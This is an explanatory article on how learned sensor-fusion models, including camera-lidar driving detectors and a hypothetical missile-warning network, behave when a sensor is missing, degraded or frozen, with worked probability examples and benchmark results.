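# How learned sensor-fusion models behave when one sensor is missing or degraded, and what this means for nuclear missile warning

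## What does it mean for a fusion model to lose a sensor?

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several instruments into one estimate. A self-driving car fuses camera images with laser ranging to find pedestrians, and a hospital model may fuse a scan, a tissue slide and a written report to predict a patient's survival. Researchers call each kind of input, such as infrared, radar, camera images or text, a modality. Engineers can write the rules for combining modalities by hand, but in learned fusion a neural network combines them, using weights (numbers that set how strongly each input counts) learned from examples. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) describes a common layout in which an encoder for each modality turns the raw data into a list of numbers called an embedding, a fusion stage mixes the embeddings, and a last stage turns the mixture into an answer.

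One such network might combine data from an infrared satellite and a ground radar. The satellite detects hot rocket exhaust, and the radar tracks objects that have risen above its horizon. The network outputs only a probability, between 0 and 1, that a missile attack is under way.

Missile warning uses both sensors because the satellite can detect a launch early, while the radar can follow the missile after its engine burns out. The two also rely on different physics, so a single fault or natural event is unlikely to cause false readings in both. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes two independent sources "using different physical principles" as the way to clarify an attack warning. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, reports that US Strategic Command uses this practice, known as dual phenomenology, to determine how threatening a possible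 missile event is.

The single network in the middle is an illustration, but a plausible one. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reports Chinese interest in fusing data from different kinds of sensors for early warning, along with optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. Its analysis treats this as a threat to dual phenomenology, which is understandable because two sensors merged into one number no longer give two separate confirmations.

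Confidence is the probability a model assigns to the answer it gives. If the model outputs a 0.97 probability of attack, its answer is "attack" with 0.97 confidence. An output of 0.03 means "no attack" with the same confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about nine hundred of every thousand answers it gives at 0.9 confidence should be correct. A model that is well calibrated with both sensors running may not be when one is missing.

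A silent failure is a wrong or unsupported output with no sign of a problem. People investigate when a program crashes, but if the radar feed dies and the network keeps outputting 0.03, the screen looks the same as on any quiet night.

### Four states that can look alike

Suppose the satellite has reported a hot plume and the radar has contributed no track. At least four different situations could lie behind that:

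- The radar works, it covers the right piece of sky, and nothing is there. This is an empty reading.
- The radar works, but the missile has not yet climbed into view.
- The radar is not working at all. Its input is a missing modality.
- The radar works badly. Its data arrive noisy, partial, late or frozen, which makes it a degraded modality.

A radar produces the same data when the sky is empty as when a missile is still below the horizon. A network can distinguish the two cases only if its inputs also include the radar's coverage and the time since the plume appeared. In tracking theory, *The Role of Bounded Fields-of-View and Negative Information in Finite Set Statistics* (LeGrand and Ferrari, 2020) treats a non-detection as evidence ("negative information") that an object is absent, but only from places where the sensor could have detected it. A radar that is switched off could not have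 detected anything, so its lack of detections is no evidence that the sky is empty.

A degraded sensor may still give a fusion model some usable information, while a missing one gives it none. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of vehicles that fuse cameras with lidar (ranging by laser). *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses notation to make the same distinction. For partial loss, each modality has a row of marks, one per moment in the sequence, and a 0 means that the features for that moment are gone. For total loss, a single mark covers the whole modality.

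Real faults do not always fit clearly into one category, missing or degraded. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) tests six kinds of sensor failure on vehicles, including fewer lidar beams, a narrowed lidar field of view, a lost camera view and the complete loss of lidar. A lidar with a narrowed field of view is degraded for the car as a whole, but missing for the purpose of detecting a pedestrian in the lost sector. A frozen radar picture may be the worst fault of all, because every frame is a valid image of the sky as it was some minutes earlier.

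Robotics programmers faced a version of this problem years ago and wrote a standard for sensors that report distance, Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements*. It describes how software had commonly recorded "nothing detected" as the sensor's maximum range, so a reading of maximum range could mean an object at exactly that distance or no object at all. Software also commonly recorded an invalid measurement as the maximum range plus one. The standard replaces these ordinary numbers with special codes: positive infinity for no object detected in range, and NaN ("not a number") for a measurement that is erroneous, invalid or missing.

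These codes distinguish an empty reading from a dead sensor, but not an empty sky from an object still out of range, since both are recorded as positive infinity. A frozen sensor gets no code because its readings look normal. A dead sensor's NaN code can also be missed. Testing whether NaN is less than or greater than a number always returns false, so a program that rejects only readings that are too low or too high will accept NaN as a valid measurement.

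### What software puts in the gap

Recent work on missing modalities gives the problem a formal shape. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, write a full input as x = (x₁, …, x_M), with one entry for each of M modalities. The model trains on full inputs only. At deployment modality m is unavailable, and the model receives

(x₁, …, x_{m−1}, ⊥, x_{m+1}, …, x_M),

where ⊥ is a null symbol. The warning network, in other words, trains on pairs of the form (infrared, radar) and must then work on (infrared, ⊥). In their tests of two-input models Sui and colleagues remove the same modality from every test example, which resembles a radar that has gone down more than it resembles a few dropped frames. The setting is narrower than the "missing modality problem" that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality*, survey, which also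 covers gaps in the training data. The distinction matters, because a model that met gaps during training had at least some chance to learn from them.

Although ⊥ works as notation, most networks cannot compute with it, because they multiply and add fixed-size arrays of numbers. Replacing it with NaN does not help, because any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. Someone therefore has to choose a substitute, and that choice determines what the rest of the network receives.

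| Put in place of the radar input | What the network then receives |
|---|---|
| Zeros | Whatever zero happens to mean on that input's scale |
| The training average | The typical radar picture in the training data |
| The last good value | The sky as it was before the failure |
| A learned "missing" token | A pattern reserved for absence, useful if training included absences |
| A reconstruction | A guess at the radar picture, computed from the infrared |

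Researchers usually compare more sophisticated methods against a baseline that replaces the missing sensor's data with zeros, or sometimes random values, according to Wu and colleagues. Monitoring networks commonly use an average instead. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistic computed on the training data, typically the sensor's mean, as the standard fallback for a dead road sensor. Repeating the last good value is a known remedy for video that loses frames in transmission.

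Some reconstruction, or imputation, techniques copy or average the missing input from similar past cases, and others train a generative model to produce it. All of them create a problem for missile warning, because a radar picture computed from infrared data contains no radar evidence. If the network treats it as radar, it counts the infrared twice.

Zero looks like the most innocent choice on the list, and a little arithmetic shows why it isn't. Shrink the warning network to a sum of two terms:

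P = 0.5 × I + 0.5 × R

Here I is the strength of the infrared signal and R the strength of the radar track, each running from 0 (nothing) to 1 (unmistakable), and P is the reported probability of attack. Suppose the satellite gives I = 0.9. If the radar also has a strong track, R = 0.9 and P = 0.9. If the radar is working and detects nothing, R = 0 and P = 0.45. If the radar loses power and the software fills in a zero, R and P have those same values. The network therefore reports the same probability whether the radar detected nothing or was not operating.

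One might object that adding zero changes nothing, so a zero must be a fair way of leaving the radar out. But the 0.5 in front of the infrared term is only right for a system in which the radar supplies the other half. Leaving the radar out properly would take a different rule, with a weight fitted to infrared alone. (What P ought to be in that case depends on how much infrared can establish by itself, so it need not be 0.9 either.)

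The meaning of zero also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Rheude and colleagues standardise their inputs by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, so zero represents the average. For one large medical dataset, they then fill most gaps with zeros. In a warning network trained mostly on quiet days, such a zero would represent a quiet sky. In one trained on an even mix of simulated attacks and calm, it would represent something halfway between the two, which no radar has ever observed. If the input were instead the raw distance to the nearest object, zero would mean that the object was at the antenna. The same dead radar could therefore push the network towards missing an attack or raising a false alarm, depending on how its inputs were formatted.

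This has happened in working software, although with lower stakes. For *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), Singh, Verma and colleagues built a system that combines five scores from three detectors to judge whether an image is AI-generated. Originally, every detector returned 0.0 when it could not read a file. A score of 0.0 also meant "confidently real", so the system treated each unreadable image as if the detectors were confident it was real. The same code produced the training data, so the fusion model learned from these false scores.

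In nine of their eleven silent defects, the software stored a failure as a value within the normal range. In another, a fault on one type of chip wiped out three of the five scores with no warning to the user, and the same document was scored as certainly AI-generated on one run (1.00) and almost certainly real on another (0.02). As they stress, this is one team's experience with one codebase, so it proves that such failures exist but not that they are common.

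The obvious fix is to tell the model which inputs are missing. In *Toward Resilient Medical Multimodal AI*, Hou, Moraros and colleagues (2026) flag each modality as present (1) or absent (0) and use a learned token in place of missing data. On 1,679 colorectal cancer patients, replacing the learned token with zeros lowered the model's C-index from 0.812 to 0.711. (The C-index is roughly the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order of survival; guessing gives 0.5.) In their own baseline model, Rheude and colleagues use a mask to exclude the missing modality from the fusion stage instead of substituting for it.

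However, a marker only helps if the model has learned how to handle it. Singh and colleagues replaced their zeros with a missing-value code and used a type of model that accepts it, but the model's training data contained no missing values. When four of the five scores were missing and the remaining one pointed to "real", the model gave a probability of 0.9985 that the image was AI-generated.

### Why good test scores do not reveal the problem

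A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that researchers use to compare models. If every case includes every input, the code that fills in for missing inputs never runs, so the score doesn't measure how well that code works. Two models with the same score can therefore behave very differently when radar data is missing.

Testing with complete data can favour the model that performs worse when sensors fail. Shabanpour and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting traffic from networks of road sensors: a coupled model that pools data from all the sensors, and a simpler one that forecasts each sensor from its own history. On one network, the coupled model's error was 42.9% lower than the simpler model's when every sensor was reporting, but 7.4% higher when half the sensors had failed and their readings were replaced with averages. They measured both figures only at sensors that never failed,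 so the coupled model's loss of accuracy came entirely from the replacement values for other sensors, which affected its forecasts through the shared representation. Road sensors are all of one kind, though, and losing half of several hundred is not the same as losing one of two modalities.

A better test takes little work. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a framework for assessing how multimodal models learn, runs each two-input model on the test set three times, with input A alone, with input B alone, and with both. Sui and colleagues call the drop in score when an input is removed the missing-modality gap. Such checks are far from routine. Rheude and colleagues, who rebuilt 19 published fusion methods, list simulating missing modalities among the experimental factors that papers leave uncontrolled or omit entirely. For the warning network, the three runs would reveal a bad response to a dead radar.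 Testing the response to a frozen radar, or to a missile still below the horizon, would require separate test cases.

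## What should a model conclude when one sensor is absent?

Running the warning network without the radar shows how its output changes, but not whether the change is correct. According to probability theory, the model should average the outputs it would give for every possible radar reading, weighting each by how probable that reading is given the infrared reading.

### The averaging rule

Write Y for the true situation (attack or no attack), I for the infrared reading and R for the radar reading. A network trained on both sensors estimates P(Y | I, R), the probability of each situation given both readings. With the radar off, it should output P(Y | I) instead. One identity connects the two:

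P(Y | I) = Σᵣ P(Y | I, R = r) × P(R = r | I)

The sum runs over every reading r that the radar could have produced. Each term is the probability, given the infrared, that Y is true and the radar reads r. Adding the terms covers every possible radar reading exactly once, so the radar drops out and only the probability of Y given the infrared remains. Statisticians call this marginalisation. (If the readings lie on a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum.)

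The left side of the identity does not include radar, so averaging over the possible radar readings is equivalent to using only the infrared evidence. A designer can therefore either train a second network on infrared alone or keep the two-sensor network and average its outputs over those readings. The two methods give the same result if both networks are accurate.

In 1992, Ahmad and Tresp's *Some Solutions to the Missing Feature Problem in Vision* set out this rule for neural networks. The usual practice then was to replace a missing input with a single value, such as zero or the mean. Tresp, Neuneier and Ahmad later gave a failed sensor in a production process as an example of the missing-feature problem.

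It assumes that the outage itself carries no information. *Tensorial Mixture Models* (2016) proves that the best guess generally also depends on the probability of that particular outage under each possible answer. If the radar is as likely to fail in peacetime as under attack, given the same infrared reading, this probability cancels out. Otherwise, the model should also account for which inputs are missing, as *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) and *Marformer* (2026) point out.

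### An illustrative example

The numbers below are invented and describe no real warning system. Suppose that before either sensor reports, the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000. The sensors behave as follows:

| Reading | Probability if attack | Probability if no attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared alarm | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 |
| Radar track | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 |
| Radar working, no track | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.101 |

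Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an attack by the ratio for each reading that arrives. An infrared alarm raises these odds from 0.001 to 0.095. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability of an attack, 0.095 / 1.095 = 0.087. The alarm is probably false even though the sensor is good, because attacks are so rare.

If the radar then reports a track, the odds rise to 0.095 × 90 = 8.55, a probability of 0.895. If the radar is working and reports no track, the odds fall to 0.095 × 0.101 = 0.0096, a probability of 0.0095. The formula for a negative reading in *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gives the same probability. If the radar is off, there is no third ratio to multiply by, and the probability stays at 0.087.

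| Radar, after an infrared alarm | Probability of attack | Best answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.087 | No attack | 0.913 |
| Working, no track | 0.0095 | No attack | 0.9905 |
| Working, track | 0.895 | Attack | 0.895 |

Multiplying the ratios is only legitimate if the two sensors err independently. If one event could fool both, a radar track would add less.

The averaging rule gives the same answer for the absent radar. After an infrared alarm, a working radar would have a track with probability 0.087 × 0.90 + 0.913 × 0.01, or about 0.087, which is close to the probability of attack only by coincidence. It would have no track with probability 0.913. Weighting the two possible outputs by these probabilities gives 0.087 × 0.895 + 0.913 × 0.0095 = 0.087.

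If the software confuses the radar's states, its estimate can change even though nothing in the sky has. A network that treats "off" as "empty" outputs an attack probability of 0.0095 instead of 0.087, understating the danger about ninefold. Of every thousand infrared alarms that arrived with the radar off, about 87 would be real attacks, but this network would predict nine or ten. A network that treats "off" as "track", perhaps because the radar froze while following an earlier object, outputs 0.895. This overstates the danger about tenfold, so a probable false alarm looks like a probable attack.

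### Why one filled-in value gives the wrong answer

It is tempting to think that a sensible substitute for the radar reading would do as well as the average. The example shows why it doesn't. Logistic regression, a simple kind of model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, can reproduce both of the full-data answers exactly. After an infrared alarm, the logarithm of its odds is −4.65 + 6.79R, where R is 1 for a track and 0 for none. So this model is perfect as long as the radar works. With the radar off, its output depends on what the software supplies for R:

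| Substitute for the radar reading | Value of R | Reported probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.0095 |
| The likeliest reading after an infrared alarm | 0 | 0.0095 |
| The average over all training data | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| The average after an infrared alarm | 0.087 | 0.017 |
| No substitute: average the two outputs | – | 0.087 |

(The third row assumes that attacks are as rare in the training data as in the example.)

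Every substitute gives an answer that is far too low, including the two that take the infrared alarm into account. The most likely radar reading after an alarm is "no track", but feeding that guess to the network as if a radar had observed it discards the 9% chance of a track, which accounts for nearly all of the danger. Averaging the input also fails, because the model's output is a curved function of R and its output at the average reading is not the average of its outputs. In a more extreme example from Ahmad and Tresp, three classes are equally likely given the one measured input. No single value for the missing input can be right, because any value puts the example well inside one class.

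*Tensorial Mixture Models* proves that filling in a missing input's most likely value can be much less accurate than averaging over its possible values. In one example, a classifier's second input is always missing. In two-thirds of cases that input would have been 1, and classes A and B are then almost equally likely, with B slightly ahead. In the remaining third it would have been 0, and the class is always A. Filling in 1 every time leads the classifier to always answer B, which is right 33% of the time. Averaging leads it to answer A, which is right 67% of the time. The example is contrived, but the paper also reports a small test on real speech. Two models each identified 78% of speech sounds from complete recordings. With half of the audio missing, the model that averaged over the gaps identified 63%. The other identified 34% with the gaps filled by the mean and 48% with a method designed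 for restoring audio.

The rule has two parts, averaging the outputs and weighting them correctly, and Ahmad and Tresp found that both matter. They trained three kinds of network on complete data to recognise seven hand gestures from fingertip positions, then deleted inputs at random. The network that had learned how the inputs were distributed, and so could weight the possibilities, did consistently better than the others. With half of its inputs missing, it still ranked the right gesture first or second 90% of the time. With complete data, it was slightly less accurate than the other two (91.4% correct, against 92% and 93.3%).

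People still fill in zeros, even though the correct rule has long been known, mainly because the weight P(R | I) is hard to obtain. A standard network learns to predict answers from readings without learning which readings occur together, so it cannot supply the weight. *Knockout* (2024) notes that even a single best guess at the missing input requires a separate model if it takes the other inputs into account. For missile warning, the weight would also have to be right for attacks, and since nobody has recordings of a nuclear missile attack, designers would have to estimate that part from simulations and test launches.

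Computing the exact average can also be slow. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) proves that it is NP-hard even for logistic regression with a fairly simple distribution of inputs, so no known method is fast in every large case. *Logistic Regression with Missing Covariates* (2018) approximates the average by drawing many plausible values for the missing inputs, given the observed ones, and combining the results. This also generates artificial radar readings, but it uses many of them in proportion to their probability, so the answer reflects the uncertainty about the radar.

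Another option is to choose a model that makes the average easy to compute. In *On the Robustness and Reliability of Late Multi-Modal Fusion using Probabilistic Circuits*, Sidheekh, Tenali and colleagues fuse the outputs of an image model and a sound model with a network built from sums and products of simple probability distributions. To leave out a modality, they set its terms to 1, and a single pass through the network then gives the exact average. Of the four fusion methods they compared on written and spoken digits, this one was the best calibrated with a modality missing. The test shows that a learned fusion model can follow the rule exactly, though recognizing ten digits is a much simpler task than missile warning.

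### More data raises confidence on average, but not every time

When a sensor disappears, a model's confidence should fall or stay the same on average. Even a perfect model can become more confident in a single case, so one such rise does not show that a model is faulty.

The proof for the average is short. Confidence is the larger of P(attack) and P(no attack). Write C(I) for confidence given infrared alone and C(I, r) for confidence given the infrared and a radar reading r. Because C(I, r) is the larger of the two probabilities, it is at least as big as each of them:

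C(I, r) ≥ P(attack | I, r) and C(I, r) ≥ P(no attack | I, r)

Average both inequalities over the possible radar readings, with weights P(r | I). By the averaging rule, the right-hand sides become P(attack | I) and P(no attack | I). The average of C(I, r) is therefore at least as big as each of these, and so at least as big as the larger one, which is C(I):

Σᵣ C(I, r) × P(r | I) ≥ C(I)

In the example, confidence after an infrared alarm is 0.913 with the radar off. With the radar on, it averages 0.087 × 0.895 + 0.913 × 0.9905 = 0.982, so a working radar raises average confidence by 0.069.

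Although confidence falls on average when a sensor is lost, it can rise in a particular case. When the infrared sensor raises an alarm and the radar has a track, the correct answer is "attack" with confidence 0.895. Without the radar, the correct answer is "no attack" with confidence 0.913. The model is right to be more confident with less evidence here, because an infrared alarm alone is much more likely to be a false alarm than an attack, and the radar track was strong evidence against a false alarm.

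A perfect model's confidence can rise when it loses a sensor, even if its answer stays the same. If the radar in the example were weaker, a track might be only ten times as likely under attack as otherwise. An infrared alarm and a radar track would then give odds of attack of 0.95, or a probability of 0.487. With both sensors, a perfect model would barely favor "no attack", at 0.513. Without the radar, that probability would return to 0.913, because losing evidence against the leading answer should raise confidence in it.

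Some of the confusion arises because "confidence" can also mean the probability of one fixed statement, such as "an attack is under way". That probability does not rise on average when data arrive. It averages 0.087 whether the radar is on or off. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* makes the general point that nobody can expect to become more confident in a fixed statement by looking for evidence. Confidence in whichever answer the evidence favours does rise on average.

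*Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bases a training method on the stricter claim. It proposes that a trustworthy classifier's confidence should never increase when a modality is removed, and it counts how often models break this rule. It supports the rule with a result about mutual information, which measures how much the inputs reveal about the answer, averaged over cases. The result therefore supports only the average version of the claim. In the example, the radar has a track in about 9% of infrared alarms, and a perfect model would break the rule in each of these cases if the radar data were removed.

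Their method also adds a training penalty equal to any rise in confidence when a modality is removed. For the radar track in the example, the penalty would be 0.913 − 0.895 = 0.018, and it would push a perfect model away from the correct probabilities. Real networks are imperfect, and Ma and colleagues report that the penalty makes theirs more reliable. Still, a single rise in confidence after a sensor is lost does not show that a model is faulty. It is fairer to check whether the model remains calibrated over many cases with the radar off, or whether it agrees with a good model trained on infrared alone.

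### Tracking filters already do this

Engineers who track moving objects have dealt with lost measurements for decades, and their standard tool, the Kalman filter, handles them correctly. The filter keeps a running estimate of an object's state, such as its position, and a variance, which is the expected squared error of that estimate. At each step it predicts where the object has gone, which adds uncertainty, then corrects the prediction with a new measurement, which reduces it.

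Consider a single position that drifts at random, with a process noise of 0.5 (the variance that the drift adds at each step) and a measurement noise of 1. If V is the current variance, the two stages are:

- Predict: V⁻ = V + 0.5
- Correct: V = V⁻ / (V⁻ + 1)

Starting from V = 0.5, prediction raises the variance to 1.0 and correction brings it back to 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5, so it stays at 0.5 after each correction while measurements keep arriving. If a measurement is lost, the filter predicts and skips the correction. Three losses in a row take the variance to 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The estimated position stays where it was because there is no measurement to change it, but the rising variance shows that the estimate is getting worse. When measurements resume, the variance drops to 0.71 after one and 0.55 after two. The filter also gives the first new measurement more weight than usual (0.71 instead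 of 0.5), because its prediction has become less reliable.

Skipping the correction follows from the theory. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues derive it by giving the filter a dummy measurement and letting its noise grow without limit. In the limit, the dummy has no effect, whatever its value. Ahmad and Tresp likewise describe a missing input as the extreme case of a noisy one. Degraded and missing sensors can therefore be placed on one scale of noise. In the filter above, for example, a measurement noise of 4 instead of 1 would leave a variance of 0.8 after the next correction, between the 0.5 of a good measurement and the 1.0 of none at all.

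But even a correct filter can make up for only so much lost data. Sinopoli and colleagues show that if the system is unstable, meaning that small deviations grow on their own, the expected error grows without limit when the share of measurements that arrive falls below a critical value. In one of their examples that value is 36%. In simulations of that system, the error grew dramatically when 30% of measurements arrived, but not when 40% did. Radars have gaps in their measurements even when nothing is broken, because one radar may have to divide its time between tracking, identifying and imaging. *Resource-Constrained Adaptive Search and Tracking for Sparse Dynamic Targets* (2014) simulated a sensor that took measurements for six steps and then none for three. Errors kept growing when the sensor spread its effort evenly over the whole area. Errors stabilized when it planned ahead and concentrated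 on the places where targets were most likely to be, provided the signal was strong enough.

The intuition that losing a sensor should lower confidence may also come from the Kalman filter. The filter's formula for variance does not contain the measured value, so a measurement always reduces the variance, however surprising it is, and losing one always leaves the variance higher than it would have been. This holds for bell-shaped uncertainty about a position, but not for a choice between "attack" and "no attack", where the effect on confidence depends on what the reading shows.

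The Kalman formulas above do not cover non-detections. LeGrand and Ferrari express the negative information from a non-detection as a formula that multiplies the prior probability of an object being at a given place by 1 − p_D, where p_D is the probability that the sensor would have detected an object there. For a radar that is off, p_D is zero and the multiplier is 1. In the warning example, suppose damage has cut the radar's chance of detecting an attack from 0.90 to 0.30, with false tracks as rare as before. The probability of attack given an infrared alarm and no radar track is then 0.063, which is much closer to the 0.087 for a dead radar than to the 0.0095 for a healthy one.

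All of these methods need correct information about the sensor's state. The filter of Sinopoli and colleagues receives a flag at each step, 1 if a measurement arrived and 0 if it did not. Suppose the sensor freezes and keeps sending its last reading while the flag stays at 1. The filter in the example then treats three copies of an old measurement as three new ones and still reports a variance of 0.5. The true variance after those three steps is about 2.4, higher than the 2.0 it would have been with no data.

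## How do a model's outputs change when a sensor drops out?

Under the averaging rule, a fusion model that loses one sensor should do about as well as a good model trained on the remaining sensor alone. In experiments, many fusion models do worse than this, and some stop detecting anything.

The closest public evidence comes from self-driving cars, which, like missile-warning systems, combine sensors that work on different physical principles and must process the data quickly. Most of the tests use nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, a lidar and several radars. A detector must draw a box around each car, pedestrian or traffic cone and give each box a confidence score.

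Researchers score detectors on precision, the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports. Keeping only high-confidence boxes usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision across recall levels, and mean average precision (mAP) averages that figure across object types. mAP ranges from 0 for a detector that reports nothing to 100 for a perfect one.

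The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. It penalizes a failing detector less than mAP does, because it measures those errors only on objects the detector found.

### When the lidar goes dark

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) took three leading camera-and-lidar detectors of the time and deleted lidar points from part or all of the circle around the car. The cameras kept working. The mAP scores on nuScenes were:

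| Detector | Full lidar view | 180° left | 120° left | No lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion (camera and lidar) | 66.9 | 29.3 | 20.3 | 0 |
| MVX-Net (camera and lidar) | 61.0 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| PointAugmenting (camera and lidar) | 46.9 | 19.5 | 13.3 | 0 |
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 56.8 | 23.5 | 15.6 | 0 |
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.9 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 34.9 |

(DETR3D uses no lidar, so its score stays the same throughout.)

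With no lidar points, all three fusion detectors reported no objects, although the objects were still visible to the cameras. The same happened on a second dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo. A detector that used only the cameras scored 34.9, so the images contained plenty of information that the fusion detectors failed to use. Even when the lidar still covered half of its full circle, all three scored below the camera-only detector.

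The cause was the order in which these detectors worked. *BEVFusion* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) explains that the detectors used lidar points, or boxes proposed from those points, to choose where in the images to look. The camera could add detail to an object the lidar had already found, but it could not introduce a new one. A warning network that used a satellite's view of the infrared plume to choose which radar returns to examine would have the same weakness, since losing the satellite would also leave it unable to use the radar.

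Liang and colleagues' detector processes each sensor separately and merges the results on a bird's-eye map of the road. When the lidar's field of view was reduced to 120°, it scored 41.5 and TransFusion scored 21.0. Separate processing removed the worst dependence on lidar, but *SB-BEVFusion* reports that detectors built around a shared bird's-eye map still perform substantially worse when either sensor is missing.

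### Missed objects look like an empty road

A detector that reports no objects because it has lost its lidar gives the car's software the same output as a detector on an empty road, so the failure is silent. A false detection is easier to investigate because it gives someone a specific object to check for.

A model that crashes when a sensor returns no data can fail silently when the sensor returns almost none. In *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, Hao, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested models that draw maps of lane dividers, crossings and road edges from camera and lidar data. None of the models could work with zero lidar points, so the researchers simulated a dead lidar by keeping a single point. With that point, the models ran but produced much worse maps.

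In the same tests, as with the traffic forecasts, the model that did better on complete data did worse after a failure. A model called HIMap scored 74.3 mAP with both sensors working, against 62.5 for an older model, MapTR. When the cameras failed, HIMap's score dropped by 68.9% and MapTR's by 40.0%. (It is unclear whether these are percentages of the original score or percentage points, but HIMap ends up behind MapTR either way.)

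Losing a sensor makes a model miss some kinds of objects more than others. Cao, Jaber and Yuan (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, recorded which sensors detected each of about 400,000 labelled objects in three driving datasets. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8% of traffic cones, nearly six times the share for trucks. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 metres, where designers usually trust the lidar. If the cameras failed, the car would therefore be more likely to miss a nearby cone than a truck.

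An average over all objects hides this pattern. In missile warning, the equivalent of the traffic cone is a missile whose engine has burned out, which the radar can follow but the infrared satellite cannot. A network might keep a good average score over a whole simulated attack and still fail on every missile after burnout.

The choice of metric can hide missed objects too. With 120° of lidar view left, TransFusion lost 70% of its mAP but only 35% of its NDS. NDS fell less because it also measures accuracy on the objects the detector still finds, and TransFusion mostly kept that accuracy. Someone who read only the NDS figure would wrongly conclude that the detector had kept most of its ability.

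### A newer detector keeps working

Detectors have improved since 2022. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, hid whole inputs at random during training, a method called modality dropout, and then tested the detector with one sensor completely off:

| Sensors working | Share of mAP kept | Approximate mAP | Share of NDS kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 74.9 | 100% |
| Lidar only (cameras lost) | 85.2% | 63.8 | 87.9% |
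| Cameras only (lidar lost) | 67.3% | 50.4 | 79.7% |

Losing the lidar degrades detection more than losing the cameras does, because cameras do not measure distance directly. A detector can recognise a car in an image and still put its box in the wrong place.

After losing one sensor, MambaFusion still outscores the detectors in the same paper that use only the remaining sensor. The better of two camera-only detectors scores 41.7 and the better of two lidar-only detectors scores 59.3, with their sensors working normally. The comparison is loose because the single-sensor detectors are older and use different networks. A fair test would train MambaFusion's own network on cameras alone and on lidar alone, then compare those versions with the full model after a sensor failure.

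Narayanan and colleagues say the remaining performance preserves essential safety margins. But they measured detection, not driving, and losing a third of mAP could mean that the detector misses pedestrians, reports pedestrians who are not there or puts boxes in the wrong place. Still, the detector can now detect objects when one sensor fails, so the collapse in 2022 came from particular designs and was not an unavoidable result of fusing sensors.

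### Noise, narrow views and frozen frames

It seems natural to expect a degraded sensor to do less harm than a missing one. With noise, that is what MambaFusion's results show:

| Fault | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 74.9 |
| Camera noise (three kinds) | 73.8 to 74.6 |
| Cameras lost | 63.8 |
| Lidar points thinned out | 74.6 |
| Lidar noise (three kinds) | 62.5 to 70.0 |
| Lidar lost | 50.4 |
| Lidar view narrowed | 46.0 |

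In the last row, the detector scored lower with part of the lidar's view missing than with no lidar at all, even though it had more data. The two figures come from separate experiments and the paper does not explain the difference, but the training suggests a reason. Modality dropout trains a network on inputs with no lidar data at all. A lidar with a narrowed view still seems to be working, so the network may treat the side with no points as empty space.

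*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) studied models that label every object and surface around a vehicle. It describes a recurring failure in which models perform worse when they combine a good sensor with a corrupted one than when they use the good sensor alone. Sensor failures and calibration drift lowered leading models' scores by 5 to 16 points on panoptic quality, a 0-to-100 measure of how well a model finds and outlines objects and surfaces.

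In missile warning, a radar with a damaged sector could therefore do more harm than one that is switched off. That depends on what the network learned about partial coverage, so testers would have to try both faults.

Detection also gets worse when a sensor repeats old data. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* tested this by replacing half of the frames with the previous frame. When the lidar frames were frozen this way, TransFusion's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 66.9 to 33.4. Its score halved, so the frozen frames seem to have been almost useless to it. Across detectors, the loss grew roughly in proportion to the share of frozen frames.

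A lidar that keeps sending an old frame and one that sends nothing can therefore have similar effects on mAP, but the model's outputs are probably very different. TransFusion detected no objects when it had no lidar points, whereas with an old frame it would tend to place objects where they used to be. In missile warning, an operator would see no tracks in the first case and out-of-date tracks in the second, and might respond to these in opposite ways.

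### A small loss can mean that the model ignored the sensor

Freezing half of the camera frames lowered TransFusion's mAP by only one point, to 65.9. The drop was small because the detector barely used the cameras, which had added just 1.5 points to its NDS, so the result is not evidence of robustness.

In more recent models that fuse cameras with radar, the outputs depend more on the camera. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, simulated attacks on one sensor at a time. Strong vertical blur on the front camera cut the mean average precision (mAP) of both object detectors they tested by about 25%, while deleting 70% of the radar points cut it by less than 3%. In one model that estimates distances, the blur made the average error five times as large, while deleting the radar points raised it by about 3%.

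Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the models use radar. A typical detector first proposes objects from the camera image, then keeps only the radar points that match a proposal and gives little weight to points it scores as unreliable. This protects the detector from false radar points, but it also means the radar can rarely reveal an object the camera missed. The 2022 detectors depended on lidar in the same way that these depend on the camera.

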